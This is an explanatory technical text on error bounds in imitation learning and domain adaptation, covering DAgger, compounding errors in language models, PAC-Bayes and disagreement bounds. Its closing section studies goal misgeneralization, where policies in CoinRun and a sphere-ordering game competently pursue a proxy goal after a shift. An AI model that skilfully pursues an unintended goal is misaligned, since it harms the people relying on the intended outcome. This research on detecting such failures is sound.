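Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also proved a bound that can grow linearly. Suppose that one wrong action, if the expert then takes over, never adds more than u to the total cost. If π differs from the expert with probability ε′ in the states that π itself visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′.

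To prove this, let π act for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds at most u times the probability that π errs at that step, and T such moves turn the expert's run into π's. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small, but it can be as large as T if mistakes are permanent.

Behaviour cloning, however, measures ε, not ε′. In the labelling example, u is 1 because an expert would give the right label at the next step regardless of the earlier labels. Yet the classifier's error rate is 28.7% on its own inputs, compared with 1% in training. The policy itself, not just the expert, must therefore have learned how to recover from a mistake, and an expert who never makes one provides no examples of recovery.

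### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell designed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to lower ε′ directly:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a policy on the expert's states and actions.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it reaches. In early rounds, the expert may take some of the actions.
3. Ask the expert which action is right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
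5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The analysis treats this as online learning, in which a learner chooses a policy in each round and then receives a loss function that may depend on the choice. Let ℓ_i(π) be the loss of π on the states that the round-i policy π_i visits. An online method has no regret if, over N rounds,

(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N,

where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight and γ_N shrinks to 0. Training on all the data so far has this property when the loss is strongly convex. Each ℓ_i(π_i) is a policy's loss on its own states, and the smallest of N numbers is no larger than their average. At least one policy therefore has ε′ ≤ ε_N + γ_N, if the loss is at least as large as the 0-1 loss. With enough data per round and about uT rounds, up to logarithms, its total cost is at most J(π*) + uTε_N plus a constant.

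This guarantee is useful only if some policy in the class can imitate the expert in all the collected states, since otherwise ε_N is large. It also requires an expert who can identify the right action in states the expert would never have entered. A planning program in a simulator can do this at any time. For a real car, somebody would have to let a half-trained policy drive, and a human would have to judge the right steering angle without controlling the car.

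The original DAgger experiments used linear models. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples. Extra laps by the expert did not improve behaviour cloning, because most of the laps were very similar. DAgger's policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that picks at random among several policies, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

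In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner with access to the game's internal state. Stages averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 units in length, and DAgger's policy travelled 2,980 units on average, or 3,030 when the expert took some of the actions in early rounds. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. On handwritten words, accuracy per character was 82% for a classifier that treated each character separately, 83.6% for one trained with the correct previous character as an input, and 85.5% with DAgger. Ross and colleagues point out that in this task only a small part of the input depends on earlier predictions.

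### What changes with log loss

The two bounds suggested that behaviour cloning needs far more data than interactive methods on long tasks. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed that the gap is smaller. The older analysis takes ε as given, whereas they studied how well a policy can match whole runs of the expert.

A simple case shows the difference. Suppose the expert belongs to a finite set Π of deterministic policies, and the learner picks any member of Π that matches every action in n recorded runs. Let p be the share of all runs in which the chosen policy differs from the expert somewhere. The earlier calculation for predictors that pass at every test hospital applies here, with runs in place of hospitals. With probability at least 1 − δ,

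p ≤ (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ))/n.

The bound on p does not depend on the length of a run, because a single mismatch rules a policy out. If the total cost of a run is at most R, the excess cost is at most Rp, since the policy and the expert have identical costs on runs without a mismatch. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, p is at most 0.17%. If the only cost is 1 for failing the task, the excess cost is at most 0.0017, whether the task takes 100 steps or 100,000. If every step can cost 1, R = T and the bound on the excess cost grows linearly with T.

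Foster, Block and Misra extend this to random experts and infinite classes by training with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action. Summed over a run, log loss measures how probable the policy makes the expert's whole sequence of actions, so minimising it brings the policy's distribution over whole runs close to the expert's. The dependence on the horizon disappears if neither R nor the richness of the policy class grows with T. A class with a separate policy for each step fails this condition because ln|Π| is proportional to T, but a network that shares parameters across steps can meet it.

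The older lower bound remains correct. The 2010 proof in effect bounds p by Tε, the expected number of mismatches per run, and multiplies by T. In the example where all mistakes come at the first step, p equals Tε, but n runs are enough to reduce p to about 1/n. This makes ε about 1/(nT) and T²ε about T/n. Foster, Block and Misra also proved that, without further assumptions about the policy class, interactive methods cannot improve on log-loss cloning when the expert is deterministic and its policy does not change over time.

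These results assume that the class contains the expert's policy. If the best policy in the class still errs independently in 1% of the expert's states, it differs from the expert in 63% of 100-step runs, and more data will not help. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies several sources of this problem. Interaction can still help, because the learner sees the states its own mistakes lead to.

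### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Matching an expert's actions exactly is also unrealistic when an action is a real number, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner that sees n noiseless values of an unknown function whose slope is at most 1. The learner can get within about 1/n of the function, but its 0-1 error is still 1 because it almost never predicts the exact value. The bound T²ε is then vacuous, and the learner's performance depends on whether small deviations grow.

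One might expect them to be harmless in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially fast. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that they can grow exponentially even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Their construction uses two possible systems. With one choice of its parameter, the state (x₁, x₂) changes as follows, where u₁ and u₂ are the actions:

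- System 1: x₁ becomes 1.5x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁, and x₂ becomes −0.75x₁ + u₂.
- System 2: x₁ becomes −0.875x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁, and x₂ becomes u₂.

Both systems are stable if the actions are 0. In the recorded runs x₁ is always 0, and the expert sets u₁ = −0.75x₂ in both systems, so the learner cannot tell from the runs which system it faces. Copying this action cancels the influence of x₂ on x₁, and that influence kept system 1 stable.

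The learner must also choose a response ax₁ to deviations it has never seen. Each step multiplies x₁ by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.875 in system 2. No value of a keeps both factors between −1 and 1. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, gives factors of about 1.19 and −1.19, so a small error grows more than 5,000-fold in 50 steps in either system. An expert who knows the system would use a = −1.5 in system 1 or a = 0.875 in system 2 and remove the error in one step.

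The general theorem covers smooth policies that depend only on the current state, with any randomness independent of that state. Let ε_n be the order of error a learner can achieve on the expert's states from n expert runs. For some system in the family, the learned policy's error in use over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T·ε_n, up to a cap. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If the system may be unstable on its own and has enough dimensions, the factor is 2^T, and this bound holds for every algorithm that learns only from the expert's runs.

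In experiments on a stable system of this kind, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell during training, but the policy performed worse when run on the system. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy because the system's stability kept their effects from accumulating. These results do not contradict the analysis of log loss, which suits discrete actions. Rounding continuous actions to a finite set does not avoid the problem, since the rounding error can also compound.

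### Changing how policies act or how experts demonstrate

One remedy is action chunking, in which a policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between. In system 2, an error left alone shrinks to 7% of its size in 20 steps, so longer gaps between reactions give it time to fade. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that if the system is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough, the squared error in use is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's runs, whatever the horizon. The chunks can be fairly short, because the required length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system and policy. The guarantee does not cover a policy that predicts several actions but chooses again after each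 one.

Chunking does not solve the problem for unstable systems, where learners need different data. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations and record the actions the expert intended, so the data include the expert's corrections of small deviations. Unlike DAgger, this takes one round of data collection and does not require asking the expert what to do in states the learner reaches. The theory requires smooth dynamics and an expert who stabilises the system. Some demonstrations must also be noise-free, because noise shifts the average path in a nonlinear system. The method did about as well as iterative methods on a simulated running robot and was more reliable than DAgger on a simulated humanoid.

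A related result by Simchowitz and colleagues explains why this can work. If a smooth, stabilising expert's states are already spread out smoothly enough, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only linearly with the horizon, apart from a term for states outside the well-covered region.

### Language models that read their own mistakes

Language models output discrete tokens, so the exponential lower bounds do not apply to them directly. But much of their training is predicting the next token of existing text, while in use their input also includes their own earlier output. Sokolov notes that researchers sometimes call the resulting failures exposure bias.

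*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) begins with the case where a mistake is never undone. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes k steps with probability p^k, so it succeeds half the time on tasks of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases this length tenfold, from about 69 steps to about 693.

One experiment tested whether real models have a constant error rate, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models tested were almost perfect at the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it had to answer without reasoning first.

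Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This measure counts an answer as right if the model adds the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes do not automatically lower it. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of the preceding text.

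This is good evidence that a model can err more often in the states it reaches itself than when it is given a correct history. If a model errs on 1% of steps before its first mistake and 5% afterwards, it makes about 2.5 mistakes in 100 steps instead of 1. Larger models could carry out more turns but still showed self-conditioning. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. In a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. These 2025 results show that compounding error depends on how a model produces its answers, so a formula with a constant error rate may not predict how well an agent that can check its work will do on a long project.

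### The environment and the objective

All these bounds assume that the policy acts in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations or answers, with the same distribution of starting states and the same effects for each action. If the effects change by η in total variation at every step, the side-by-side argument bounds the increase in a policy's expected cost by T(T − 1)η/2. For η = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is about 5, even for a policy that copies the expert perfectly. DAgger does not protect against such a change unless the policy collects data in the new environment.

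The objective affects the bounds only through the cost function. The bound T²ε holds for every cost function with values between 0 and 1 per step, so the learner does not need to know which one applies, but u in the linear bound depends on the cost function. Both bounds compare the policy with the expert, so a policy can meet them and still perform badly if the expert does. They depend only on which actions the policy takes, regardless of what goal those actions might serve.

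## What the bounds come to for deep networks

For a deep network, the basic bound is usually vacuous, even if the network works well on the target. Half the HΔH-divergence is usually close to 1, the sampling terms are far above 1, and λ is unknown.

### Why the terms become uninformative

A large network can learn to tell almost any two collections of images apart. If H contains such a network and one that always outputs 0, half the divergence is 1, as it was for unions of intervals on the alternating strips.

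In many dimensions, even linear classifiers can nearly separate the domains. Suppose the source inputs have 1,000 independent standard normal coordinates, and each coordinate's mean is 0.1 higher in the target. The total variation distance between the domains in any one coordinate is only 0.04. But the sum of the coordinates combines the evidence from all of them. The two means are |μ| = 0.1·√1000 = 3.16 apart, and the total variation between the full distributions is

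2Φ(|μ|/2) − 1 = 2Φ(1.58) − 1 ≈ 0.89.

A linear rule that divides the space halfway between the means achieves this value, so half the divergence for linear classifiers is also 0.89. With 4,000 coordinates it is 0.998. Suppose the label in both domains is 1 when the first coordinate is positive and 0 otherwise. A classifier that uses only the sign of this coordinate is always right, so λ is 0, but the bound on its target error is 0.89 in the first case and 0.998 in the second.

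Model size causes a separate problem. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, note that the VC dimension of common networks with p parameters and l layers is at least of order p·l·log(p/l). For 25 million parameters and 50 layers, that is about 16 billion, ignoring constants. Even without distribution shift, the sampling term in the ordinary guarantee stays above 1 until the number of examples is about 18 times the VC dimension, or about 300 billion labelled images for this network.

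Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published adaptation bounds. None of the original papers had computed its whole bound, and 22 of the bounds contained a term that could not be estimated even under covariate shift with overlapping supports. Many also require a search for the worst predictor in H, which is intractable for neural networks.

### PAC-Bayes bounds on digits and X-rays

Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds for real networks. To avoid the VC dimension, they used PAC-Bayes analysis, which bounds the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution ρ over weights. The bound depends on how far ρ is from a prior distribution π, which must be independent of the examples used to evaluate the bound. For a γ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, David McAllester's version for a single domain states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

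average true error ≤ (1/γ) · average training error + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m).

Each distribution is a set of trained weights plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, so KL(ρ‖π) is the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by 2σ². Suppose σ is 0.03 and a small network has 60,000 weights, each 0.03 away from its value in the prior. KL(ρ‖π) is then 30,000. With 50,000 examples and γ = 1/2, the last term is 1.2, which makes the bound vacuous. If each weight is only 0.003 away, KL(ρ‖π) is 300 and the term is 0.012.

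A random initialisation is usually far from the final weights, so Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the source data to find a closer prior. They trained a network for one epoch on that part and centred the prior π on its weights. They then trained the same network for five epochs on all the source data, centred ρ on the result, and evaluated the bounds on the examples they had not used for the prior.

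Shift enters each of the four bounds differently:

- The importance-weighting bound weights the training errors and multiplies the last term by the largest density ratio. A ratio of 11 raises the 0.012 in the example to 0.13.
- The multiplicative bound, from Pascal Germain and colleagues, applies the largest ratio to the source error as well.
- The additive bound, from the same group, uses the difference between domains in how often two networks drawn from ρ disagree. It also contains a term that requires target labels.
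- The last bound adds the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance between the two input distributions.

The tests were deliberately easy. One used different mixtures of MNIST and MNIST-M as source and target, and the task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The other used chest X-rays from two collections, with 20% of the target collection moved into the source. Both designs made the source and target supports overlap. The largest density ratio was about 11, and the researchers supplied the exact weights.

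All four bounds were vacuous on both tasks with an ordinary prior. With the data-dependent prior, some fell below 1. The additive bound was the tightest, but only because the researchers used target labels to compute it. The importance-weighting bound was nearly as tight and needed no target labels. Non-vacuous bounds for neural networks are therefore possible, but under conditions that many adaptation problems do not meet. For example, photographs of house numbers and scans of handwritten digits hardly overlap as images. The guarantee also covers the average over random networks, while a developer normally deploys one.

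### Replacing λ with an assumption about a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the error of a single trained network h. They define the disagreement discrepancy between h and another predictor h′ as

Δ(h,h′) = ε_T(h,h′) − ε_S(h,h′).

If y* is the true labelling function, then ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h,y*) exactly. The last term is unknown, so they train a critic h′ to make Δ(h,h′) as large as possible and assume that

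Δ(h,y*) ≤ Δ(h,h′).

In other words, if the critic supplied the true labels, the error of h would rise at least as much from source to target as it really does. This assumption takes the place of λ in the bound with the disparity discrepancy. With n_S held-out source examples and n_T held-out target inputs, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ source error + Δ(h,h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T) ),

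where the first two terms are measured on the held-out data. There is no VC dimension, because the critic is fixed before the evaluation. For 10,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 percentage points. With only 68 target inputs, as in the smallest test sets they used, it is about 19 points.

The critic is a linear classifier whose input is either the network's final features or its logits, the scores it gives each label. This restriction keeps the bound from being vacuous. In the Gaussian example, a linear critic that disagrees with h on much of the target must also disagree with it on some of the source. With 1,000 coordinates, the best linear critic has a disagreement discrepancy of about 0.32, far below the 0.89 from the HΔH-divergence. As the number of coordinates grows, its discrepancy approaches 0.54 instead of 1.

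The same restriction can make the assumption false. In the earlier example with 200 interleaved points, "always 0" may be wrong on the whole target, so Δ(h,y*) is 1, but no threshold critic has a discrepancy above 0.01. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that real-world labels are not chosen to defeat a particular network, and that simple functions of a network's features often classify shifted data well. They also note that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so it holds on exactly the shifts where the bound is correct, and checking whether it holds requires target labels.

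Tests of the bound used 11 collections of images, covering everyday objects, satellite photographs and tumour tissue. With a critic on the logits and δ = 0.01, the bound held in 98.9% of cases for networks trained without a domain-adversarial method. It remained non-vacuous even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. With a critic on all the features, it always held but was looser.

For domain-adversarial networks such as DANN, the bound with logits held in only 75% of cases. A critic with discrepancy Δ yields a domain classifier with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. If training has made the features so similar that no such classifier exceeds 55% accuracy, no critic can have discrepancy above 0.1, whatever the true target error. In the earlier example where φ aligned two intervals with opposite labels, every critic's discrepancy is 0 and the target error is 1.

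*ODD* (2025) tightens the bound by choosing a critic that disagrees less with the network where source and target overlap. This is reasonable under covariate shift, since the source labels show how to label inputs in the overlap. Under concept shift, the labels there may have changed, and a critic that disagrees less could fail to detect the change.

### Predicting accuracy without a guarantee

Other methods predict target accuracy from patterns seen in earlier experiments. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues reported that if you plot many models' source and target accuracies on the same pair of domains, applying Φ⁻¹ to both, the points often lie close to a straight line. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. If the line has slope 1 and intercept −0.5, a model with 90% source accuracy should have about 78% target accuracy, and a model with 95% should have about 87%.

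Fitting the line between source and target accuracy requires target labels to measure the accuracy of some of the models. Christina Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that the rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires only unlabelled inputs. Neither pattern holds on every shift. Tumour images from new hospitals are a known exception to the accuracy pattern.

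Thresholded confidence works with a single network. It sets a confidence level so that the share of held-out source examples below it equals the source error, then uses the share of target inputs below that level as the predicted target error. For a network with 10% source error, the level is set so that 10% of held-out source examples fall below it. If 25% of target inputs fall below the same level, the predicted target error is 25%. This prediction is too low if the shift makes the network confidently wrong.

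Rosenfeld and Garg compared their bound with several such methods. The table covers networks trained without a domain-adversarial method, except in the last column.

| Method | Average gap between predicted and true accuracy | Cases where true accuracy was at least the prediction | Same, for domain-adversarial networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 2% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
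| Critic on all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 75% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% | 42% |

Thresholded confidence gave better estimates on average, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points. The overestimates grew as true accuracy fell.

A simple correction removes much of this difference. Rosenfeld and Garg subtracted a safety margin from each prediction, chosen on the other datasets to make 95% of predictions safe. Thresholded confidence was then safe in 94.4% of cases, with the same average gap as the critic on logits. When it failed, it still overestimated accuracy by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for the critic. The margin also relies on the new shift being similar to those used to choose it, which is much like assuming a meta-distribution over domains.

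*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tested methods for predicting whether a language model's answer to a given prompt is correct. The prompts came from five tasks, each with two kinds of shift. Adding typos to a task about prices lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 80%, and rephrasing the templates of another task lowered it from 98% to 71%. Methods that used internal features with a causal role in producing the answer were significantly more robust than those using other features. One of them, which simulates counterfactual changes to the model's computation, did best in eight of the ten tests.

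These results suggest that knowing how a model reaches its answers helps, but they do not provide a bound. Internal features also cannot reveal a change in the labelling rule alone, such as the earlier swap of hospital codes, because the model's computations stay the same.

### A bound with two transport terms

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) includes the labels in its measure of shift. It starts from a flaw in bounds that compare the labelling functions f_S and f_T at the same input. If the source never produces an input, f_S can take any value there without changing the source distribution, so the average difference between f_S and f_T is not well defined.

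They compare nearby inputs instead. A coupling γ pairs source inputs with target inputs so that each side keeps its own distribution. The covariate term is

S_cov = min over γ of [ average distance between paired inputs + β · KL(γ‖S×T) ],

where S×T stands for pairing the inputs at random. With β = 0 this is the Wasserstein distance. A positive β makes the best coupling γ* unique and speeds up the calculation. The concept term uses the pairs in γ*:

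S_cpt = average over pairs of the Wasserstein distance between their label distributions.

The resulting bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L_h·L′·S_cov + L·S_cpt.

The Lipschitz constant L_h is the most that the predictor's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. L′ and L limit how fast the loss changes with the prediction and the true label, respectively. Both are 1 for the absolute loss.

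For the interleaved points with β = 0, the best coupling pairs each odd-numbered point with the even-numbered point to its right. The predictor "always 0" has L_h = 0, so the covariate term vanishes. If the target labels are all 1, every pair has different labels, so S_cpt is 1 and the bound equals the target error of 1. If the target labels are all 0, the bound and the target error are both 0.

The bound distinguishes these cases because S_cpt uses target labels, which is what Chen and Xia mean by calling the bound estimable. A developer with those labels could measure the target error directly, so the bound is more useful for finding out how much of a failure comes from changed inputs and how much from changed labels.

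The covariate term can still be very loose. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 coordinates, the Wasserstein distance is 3.16. A logistic regression with a weight of 4 on the first coordinate and 0 on the others has L_h = 1, so its covariate term is 3.16, even though the only coordinate it uses moves by 0.1. L_h is hard to compute for large networks, so Chen and Xia treat the network's learned features as the inputs and its final linear layer as h. The constant for that layer is proportional to the largest distance between two labels' weight vectors.

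To reduce the error in estimating S_cov in many dimensions, Chen and Xia split each sample in half and use the distance between halves from the same domain as a correction. They prove that the corrected estimate converges when β = 0, but their main experiments use β = 0.2.

They tested the bound on three tasks:

- **Enzyme stability.** The data came from a public competition to predict how mutations affect the temperature at which an enzyme changes state. A small network learned from 60 enzyme families, and the other 120 each served as a target. The estimated bounds were mostly slightly above the measured errors, and concept shift accounted for much of the increase in error.
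- **ColoredMNIST.** In this set of 70,000 coloured digits, the relation between colour and label changes across domains. The bound followed the test error closely over the course of training. Two methods that align features had lower bounds and lower errors than pooled training.
- **PACS.** The bound was looser here, but it still rose and fell with the test error within each run.

Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, also study sensitivity to input changes, but in recurrent networks, which process sequences. They fit a linear model to how the network's internal state evolves, treat the shift as a disturbance to the inputs, and calculate the largest effect it can have. The analysis is only as reliable as this linear approximation. They describe a general trade-off between assumptions broad enough to cover realistic shifts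 and bounds tight enough to be informative.

### Ranking models with a loose bound

A bound above 1 could still help a developer choose between models if it overestimates each model's target error by about the same amount. But the basic bound ranks the predictors in H exactly by source error, because its other two terms, half the divergence and λ, are the same for all of them. That ranking is often right when accuracy on the line holds, but the theorem doesn't establish when it holds.

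Comparing different representations or training sets can be more informative, because the divergence then varies. In early experiments on product reviews, a simplified bound was a good guide to weighting the training data, but choosing the features with the lowest proxy A-distance would have meant rejecting the better ones that Glorot and colleagues learned.

Breitholtz and Johansson tested whether the bounds could help decide when to stop training and which of three network architectures to choose. The bounds and the target error reached their lowest values at different points in training, because KL(ρ‖π) keeps growing as the weights move away from the prior. The bounds tended to be lower for the architectures that did better on the target, but the researchers considered three architectures too few for a firm conclusion.

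Chen and Xia's bound followed test error more closely, but it used the target labels, so we can't conclude from it how well a developer could rank models without them. The theory also led to a training method, DANN, whose results were mixed.

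## Why a bound on loss cannot tell a wrong goal from lost competence

Even a tight bound for a deep network would limit only its average loss, and systems with the same average loss can fail in different ways. In an unfamiliar building, a delivery robot might get stuck in a corner, or it might travel efficiently to the wrong room. Researchers describe the first failure as capability misgeneralization and the second as goal misgeneralization.

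### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect reward. In their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy earns little reward after a shift because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces:

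p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d).

The first sum runs over reward functions R that the policy might be pursuing. The second runs over "devices" d, which are rules for acting that need not serve any goal. The weights η are prior probabilities. If reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives a definition that also covers systems trained without reward. The system's behaviour after the shift must fit some goal other than the intended one, and the system must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it do that task well. Without the second condition, the definition would include systems that had lost the ability to do the intended task. Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally.

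One of their examples shows both lost competence and a wrong goal in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it had learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully around obstacles and did far worse than a random policy, collecting one penalty after another even though its inputs included the penalties.

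### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the policy still reached the end of the level competently but generally ignored the coin.

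Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* policy in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves. The difference is probably too large to be chance over so many levels, but the reward alone doesn't show whether the policy sometimes sought the coin or was just better at avoiding monsters and lava. Its behaviour suggests the latter. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, and Shah and colleagues found in their own replication that making the coin invisible hardly changed the policy's reward.

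Langosco and colleagues found that the policy sought the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication, training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the policy to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, the policy kept heading for that corner until the region where the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

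### One bound for different goals

Suppose we reduce CoinRun to a single decision. The input is a screen showing a coin, and the policy can move left, move right or stay still. The correct action is to move towards the coin, which is always on the right in source screens but on the left in 40% of target screens. The intended policy moves towards the coin, while a proxy policy always moves right. They agree on every source input and disagree on a fraction p = 0.4 of target inputs.

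If both policies belong to H, half the HΔH-divergence is at least p. If H contains no other policies, it is exactly 0.4. Both policies have a source error of 0, and λ is 0 because the intended policy is right everywhere. The bound on target error is therefore 40% for both, although the true error is 0% for the intended policy and 40% for the other. The bound correctly reflects that policies that fit the source may disagree on the target, but it does not show which one the learner has found. The disparity discrepancy, which depends on the learner's own predictor, is also 0.4 for both.

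Knowing that λ = 0 does not help either, because it means only that H contains a good policy, not that training found it. Shah and colleagues explain that the policy training finds depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a model and training method to favour some solutions over others, and on chance factors such as the initial weights. No term in the bound measures either.

Now suppose 2% of source screens come from the target, as in the CoinRun experiment. The proxy's source error rises to 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%, so a learner with enough data can rule it out. Yet half the divergence falls only from 0.4 to 0.392, so the bound for the intended policy is still 39.2%. The transfer exponent reflects the improvement better, because target error is now at most 50 times source error and so must approach 0 as source error does.

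Even the exact target error may not be enough to tell a wrong goal from lost competence, as a third policy shows. Suppose the source is the original one and 40% of target screens have an unfamiliar background, regardless of where the coin is. This broken policy moves towards the coin on familiar backgrounds and stays still on unfamiliar ones.

| Policy | Source error | Target error | Target error, coin on left | Target error, coin on right | Share of target screens where it moves right |
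|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Proxy | 0% | 40% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Broken | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 36% |

The proxy and the broken policy disagree on 64% of target screens, so adding the broken policy to H raises the bound to 64% for all three. A tighter bound would not separate the proxy from the broken policy either. They have the same source error and the same target error, so any function of those errors has the same value for both.

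A loss capped at 1 also does not measure how much harm a competent policy can do. Suppose each wrong move by the proxy causes 1,000 units of damage, while wrongly staying still causes 1. Both policies have a 0-1 loss of 0.4, but the expected damage is 400 units for the proxy and 0.4 for the broken policy.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a learned model of its environment and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is systematically wrong, a better model of the environment may make the policy more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. An improvement that reduces capability misgeneralization could therefore increase goal misgeneralization.

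### Measuring outcomes or true reward

Using a loss that measures outcomes, not whether each action matches the right one, solves part of the problem. If the loss is the damage done, it is 400 for the proxy and 0.4 for the broken policy. In the game with coloured spheres, doing nothing or acting at random usually earned a reward of 0 or 1, while following the wrong bot led to large penalties. Scoring so far below random is hard without considerable skill, so a very low reward is evidence of goal misgeneralization.

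However, different failures can have the same outcome. If moving away from the coin and staying still both count only as missing it, the proxy and the broken policy each earn the true reward on 60% of target screens. In CoinRun, the true reward barely separated a skilful policy from one that moved right at random. Because the true goal and the proxy earn the same reward in every training level, training on the true reward cannot favour one over the other.

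The guarantee also weakens when the loss can be large. If damage ranges from 0 to 1,000 rather than 0 to 1, the total variation term in the cruder bound is 1,000 times larger, so even a total variation distance of 0.01 allows 10 units of additional expected damage.

Several losses together are more informative than one. The last column of the table shows each policy's score under a different reward function, which rewards moving right. This distinguishes the proxy, which scores the maximum, from the broken policy, which scores only 36%. In principle, the expected values of enough reward functions determine how often a policy takes each action in each state. The argument therefore applies to a single average loss and doesn't rule out identifying a wrong goal from behaviour.

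### The cost of further evidence

To test a policy against other reward functions, someone has to think of the right ones. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" both fit the CoinRun policy's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues separated them by letting the policy pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 runs that reached the wall. In another maze, they trained a policy to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to follow colour instead of shape. Each test can distinguish only between goals that would lead to different behaviour in that test.

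Armstrong and colleagues automated part of this search with ACE, a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI:

1. Record the first 50 steps in each of 50 test levels, without any reward information.
2. Compare these records with the training data to produce two candidate reward functions. One turned out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded getting the coin.
3. Show a person a typical high-scoring image for each candidate, and ask which is right.
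4. Train the policy for 100,000 more steps on the chosen reward function.

The new policy collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. Without the human choice, a policy that pursued the average of the two candidates collected it in 65.42%. The human choice is enough only because the right answer is one of two candidates, as with the single target label in the example of the interleaved points. The extra training was short, which also suggests that the policy already had most of the skills it needed, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires.

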